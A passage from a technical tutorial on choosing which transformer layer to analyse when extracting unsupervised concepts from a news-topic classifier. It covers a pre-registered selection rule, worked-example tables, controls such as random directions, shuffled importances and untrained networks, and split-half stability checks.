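| MLP output, block 9 | 0.55 | 96% | 92% | 14 | 2 |
| MLP output, block 12 | 0.63 | 98% | 96% | 13 | 8 |
| Pooled vector | 0.88 | 99% | 25% | 9 | 16 |

A prediction is "kept" if the classifier still chooses the same topic after the analyst replaces the activations. A concept counts as found from all three starts if its vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with a vector in each of the other two dictionaries. It restates a class if its coefficient alone can separate that class from the other three with at least 95% accuracy. For comparison, always answering "not sport" would be right 75% of the time. A concept for football matches wouldn't restate the sport class,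 because many sports articles are about something else.

Reconstruction is most accurate at the residual stream after block 3, but the rebuilt activations preserve only 58% of the predictions. This could happen if most of the variation there reflected something like a word's position in the article, which 20 concepts can capture but which doesn't affect the topic. The pooled vector preserves the most predictions.

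Neither one wins under the rule that the analyst wrote down beforehand:

- Replacing the site's activations with their average must change at least half of the predictions.
- Rebuilt activations must keep at least 95% of the predictions.
- At least 15 of the 20 concepts must appear from all three starts.
- Among the sites that remain, choose the one with the fewest concepts that restate a class.

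The first condition removes all four MLP outputs. Their rebuilt activations keep 96–98% of the predictions, but so does almost any other replacement, because the residual stream bypasses the MLP. The second condition removes the residual stream after blocks 3 and 6. The pooled vector fails the third, probably because its activations form little more than four groups, which semi-NMF has to divide into 20 concepts. That leaves the residual stream after blocks 9 and 12. Block 9 is the better choice because only three of its concepts restate a class, compared with 12 at block 12.

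The last condition matters when an analyst wants to know why the classifier chose a class. For example, a concept that means "business" doesn't explain why the classifier labeled an article about a phone maker as business. An analyst who only wants exact importance scores could reasonably drop this condition and use the pooled vector with fewer concepts.

The thresholds are judgement calls. If the analyst had required 97% of predictions instead of 95%, they would have chosen block 12, and they should report this in the write-up. They shouldn't adjust the thresholds after seeing the table.

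### Why the choice needs its own data

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose that removing a concept changes 10% of predictions at all nine sites, and the analyst measures this on 225 articles per site. Each measurement then has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the nine sites will score about 13% on average, and the best of all 27 fits about 14%. On new articles, either winner would average 10%. Sites measured on the same articles have partly shared errors, which usually reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

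Searching many concepts at many sites also produces false discoveries. With 20 concepts at nine sites, we would expect nine of the 180 combinations to correlate with any irrelevant label at the usual 5% significance level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that directions at several layers of a BERT with random weights correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparently meaningful activity in a dead salmon shown photographs of people. The paper acknowledges that a standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations in BERT. However, the correction works only if the analyst counts every site, which is one reason to report them all.

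The criterion for choosing a layer also matters. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), which studies models that recognise individual animals, uses layer 9 because steering the model there gave the best balance between a strong effect and lost performance. That is a sensible choice for steering, but a strong effect at layer 9 is weak evidence that the layer is special, because the researchers chose the layer for that effect.

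Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, argues that the analyst should choose the site by what its activations represent, fix it before looking at any intervention, and analyse the test data once. The rule in the worked example is a little looser, because swapping in rebuilt activations is itself an intervention. However, it does not select on the effect of removing a single concept, which the final test measures. Fresh test data would correct the inflated score even if the analyst had selected on that effect, so the stricter rule seems more important when data are too scarce for three separate sets.

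### Removing a concept, and four controls

The selection articles include technology articles that the classifier labeled as business. At block 9, the most important concept for these errors has the top words "quarterly, profit, shares, analysts". The analyst names it "company results", then checks it on the test articles, where the classifier makes the same mistake 100 times. Removing the concept at every token changes 64 of these predictions to "technology".

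The first control is to remove **random directions** instead of the concept, which shows whether the prediction would have changed whatever the analyst removed. Removing a concept subtracts its coefficient times its vector, so the analyst should subtract a vector of the same length along the random direction.

| Removed at block 9, with changes of equal size | Predictions that become "technology" (of 100) |
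|---|---|
| Company results concept | 64 |
| Random direction | 1 |
| Random direction that follows the spread of the activations | 9 |
| Another concept from the same dictionary | 14 |

A random direction is a weak baseline because, in a space of $d$ dimensions, its expected squared overlap with any given direction is only $1/d$, or 0.13% for 768 dimensions. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, the companion study on concept zones, Henry (2026) removed labelled concepts from 29 language models. Removing the concept's direction reduced the separation between contrasting texts by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. Henry found that the ratio between these reductions grows in proportion to the width of the model, so it can't be used to measure the effect's size.

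Eftekharizadeh gives an example where comparing only with a random direction would have been misleading. Language models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had picked a certain wrong option, then explained their answers. In one model, a direction representing the expert's choice had a larger effect on the explanation than a random direction with matched geometry, in all three seeds. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had picked.

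Unsupervised concepts have no labels to scramble, so the closest equivalent to a scrambled-label control is probably another concept from the same dictionary, since both concepts come from the same fitting procedure and activations. Measured against that control, the company results concept accounts for 50 of the 100 errors rather than 64.

**Shuffled importances** test the ranking. The analyst keeps the concepts, randomly reassigns their importance scores, and repeats the deletion test. In the example, removing the three top-ranked concepts changes 58% of all test predictions with the original scores and 12% on average with shuffled scores. If the two figures were close, either the scores would be useless or the site would be so easy to disrupt that removing any three concepts would change many predictions.

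Running the same method on an **untrained network** shows how much of a result comes from the text and the architecture. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models and of copies with randomised weights. In many settings, the SAEs trained on the random copies reconstructed activations about as well, and another language model could describe their concepts about as accurately. The gap was wider for the smallest models. The accuracy of the descriptions dropped to near chance only when each word got a new random embedding every time it appeared, which suggests that a random network preserves enough information about word identity to produce describable concepts.

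Heap and colleagues found one measure that distinguished the trained models from the random copies. In the trained models, concepts at later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random copies they stayed tied to one or a few. This measure is more useful for choosing a layer than an interpretability score. If the concepts at block 9 are at least as tied to single words as those in a random encoder, there is little reason to prefer block 9 to the embeddings.

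In the news example, the variance explained after block 3 is 0.90 in a randomised encoder and 0.91 in the trained one, so the best reconstruction score in the table reflects almost nothing the classifier learned. The analyst can't compare predictions kept, because a random network has no meaningful predictions to keep. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests less drastic alternatives, such as randomising one block or using a partly trained checkpoint. For a fine-tuned classifier, the pretrained encoder is an obvious baseline. Fine-tuning didn't create a concept that is already present there, though the concept may still drive the classifier's decision.

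Comparing the selected layer with a **randomly chosen layer** tests whether the selection rule was worth using. Once the choice is final, the analyst repeats the removal at all nine sites, each time removing the site's most important concept for the 100 errors and subtracting the effect of removing another concept from the same dictionary.

| Site | Block 3 | Block 6 | Block 9 | Block 12 | Pooled vector |
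|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 6 | 31 | 50 | 57 | – |
| MLP output | 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 | – |
| Input to the head | – | – | – | – | 60 |

A site picked at random from the nine would score 24 on average. That comparison overstates block 9's advantage, because anyone familiar with transformers would expect a single MLP output to have little effect. The other five sites average 41, so the rule's advantage is modest. Block 12 and the pooled vector score higher than block 9, but the concept removed there is roughly "business" itself, so removing it was bound to reduce the number of business predictions.

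The report should include both nine-site tables, the rule and its thresholds, and the results of the controls. It might conclude that, at block 9, vocabulary about company results accounts for about half of the technology articles that the classifier puts under business. It should not conclude that the classifier detects company results *at* block 9, since the stream is a running total that includes the output of earlier blocks.

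### How stable is automatic selection?

A reliable selection method should pick much the same layer when it runs on different data. Henry tested this for labelled concepts. The direction that separates contrasting texts changes a lot within a concept allocation zone. The directions at the start and end of a zone had an average cosine similarity of 0.285, while two estimates at the same layer from different halves of the data usually had a similarity of about 0.97. Henry's method therefore takes the direction at the end of the zone and applies it at the next layer, or at the last layer if the zone extends that far.

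For 134 combinations of concept and model, Henry split the concept's texts in half and selected a layer using each half. The two halves gave the same layer in only 55.2% of cases, but this instability hardly affected the results. Removing the concept at the selected layers worked better than removing it at the layers of peak separation in 84.3% of cases when selection and testing used the same half, and in 83.6% when they used different halves. The method seems to find a good region of the network, and the exact layer within it matters little. Palit and colleagues report something similar. Among layers where a probe's accuracy was close to its peak, the circuits they traced from adjacent layers overlapped by at least 90%.

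Henry also compared the selected layers with randomly placed windows of the same width in 13 models, with less encouraging results. The selected layers did better in 169 of 221 cases (76%), but in three models they did worse more often than better. One was GPT-2, where removing a concept often *increased* the separation, so the comparison means little there. The other two were versions of Qwen2.5, and Henry has no explanation for their results. Only 19% of cases were statistically significant, so the method may help on average but give an analyst little confidence about any particular concept.

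Some of the instability comes from having too little data. For Gemma-2-2B, the two halves of the data gave the same layer for only 3 of 16 concepts, and the agreement between their directions was only 0.76. Henry estimates that this model needs about 15 times as many texts as GPT-2 for equally stable directions, and recommends a split-half check before applying the method to any new model. The check takes little compute and works just as well for a dictionary, which can be fitted on each half of the data to see whether the same concepts appear and the same site scores best.

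Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *Concept Probing*, select a layer for each labelled concept based on how informative and how regular the layer's representations are with respect to that concept. They tested the method on a range of models and datasets. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) derives its criteria from several hypotheses about why middle layers can work better than the last one. One hypothesis is that middle layers compress redundant information but keep what the task needs. Both methods look for the layer where a probe will work best rather than the one where a concept most affects the output.

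These methods don't transfer directly to unsupervised concepts. They score every layer on the same labelled concept, but an unsupervised method finds a different set of concepts at each site, so the only common target is the classifier's own output. Using the predicted class as the labelled concept would favour the latest layers, where the classes are easiest to separate, and bring back the problem of concepts that restate the class.

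Labelled methods are more useful after the unsupervised search. Their main limitation, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also notes, is that the analyst must already know which concept to look for. Once the search has found "company results", the analyst can collect articles with and without financial results and use a method like that of Ribeiro and colleagues to find the layer where the distinction is clearest. The 55.2% figure is specific to Henry's method and data, but it is a good reason to describe the chosen site as "around block 9" unless a split-half check supports a more exact location.

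### Signs that a choice has gone wrong

**Concepts that restate the class labels** do well on faithfulness tests, so the analyst has to check for them separately. Using fewer concepts makes the list shorter but no more informative. Choosing an earlier site is the better remedy, provided it still preserves the predictions.

**If the concepts vanish when the starting point changes**, the analyst can reduce the number of concepts until most of them recur, or report only the ones that recur. A concept can recur without being relevant. In the example, the residual stream after block 3 has the most stable concepts of the nine sites but almost no effect on the errors.

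**Reconstruction is good, but removing the concepts does nothing.** An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features behind them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. A dictionary could easily miss a rare concept that decides a few hundred articles.

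On real activations from language models, Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. Those dictionaries had 32 times as many concepts as the activations had dimensions, which gives even random vectors a good chance of lying near something useful. Twenty random vectors in 768 dimensions lack this advantage, so a small dictionary that can't clearly beat them has failed an easy test.

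If removing a concept has no effect, the classifier may still use that concept, with another part of the network making up for the loss. Eftekharizadeh calls such a result "not established", which applies only to the site, concept vector and intervention strength that the analyst tried.

An analyst who suspects a backup route can remove the concept at several depths at once, but the result may be hard to interpret. When Henry did this in Qwen2.5-7B, removing a concept at all of its selected layers usually worked better than removing it at the best single layer, but in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL it never did. The combined removal may have failed to help there because the early removal changes the later activations, so the concept vector fitted to the original activations no longer points in the right direction. Refitting the later vector after the early removal would test this, but Henry hasn't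 yet done so.
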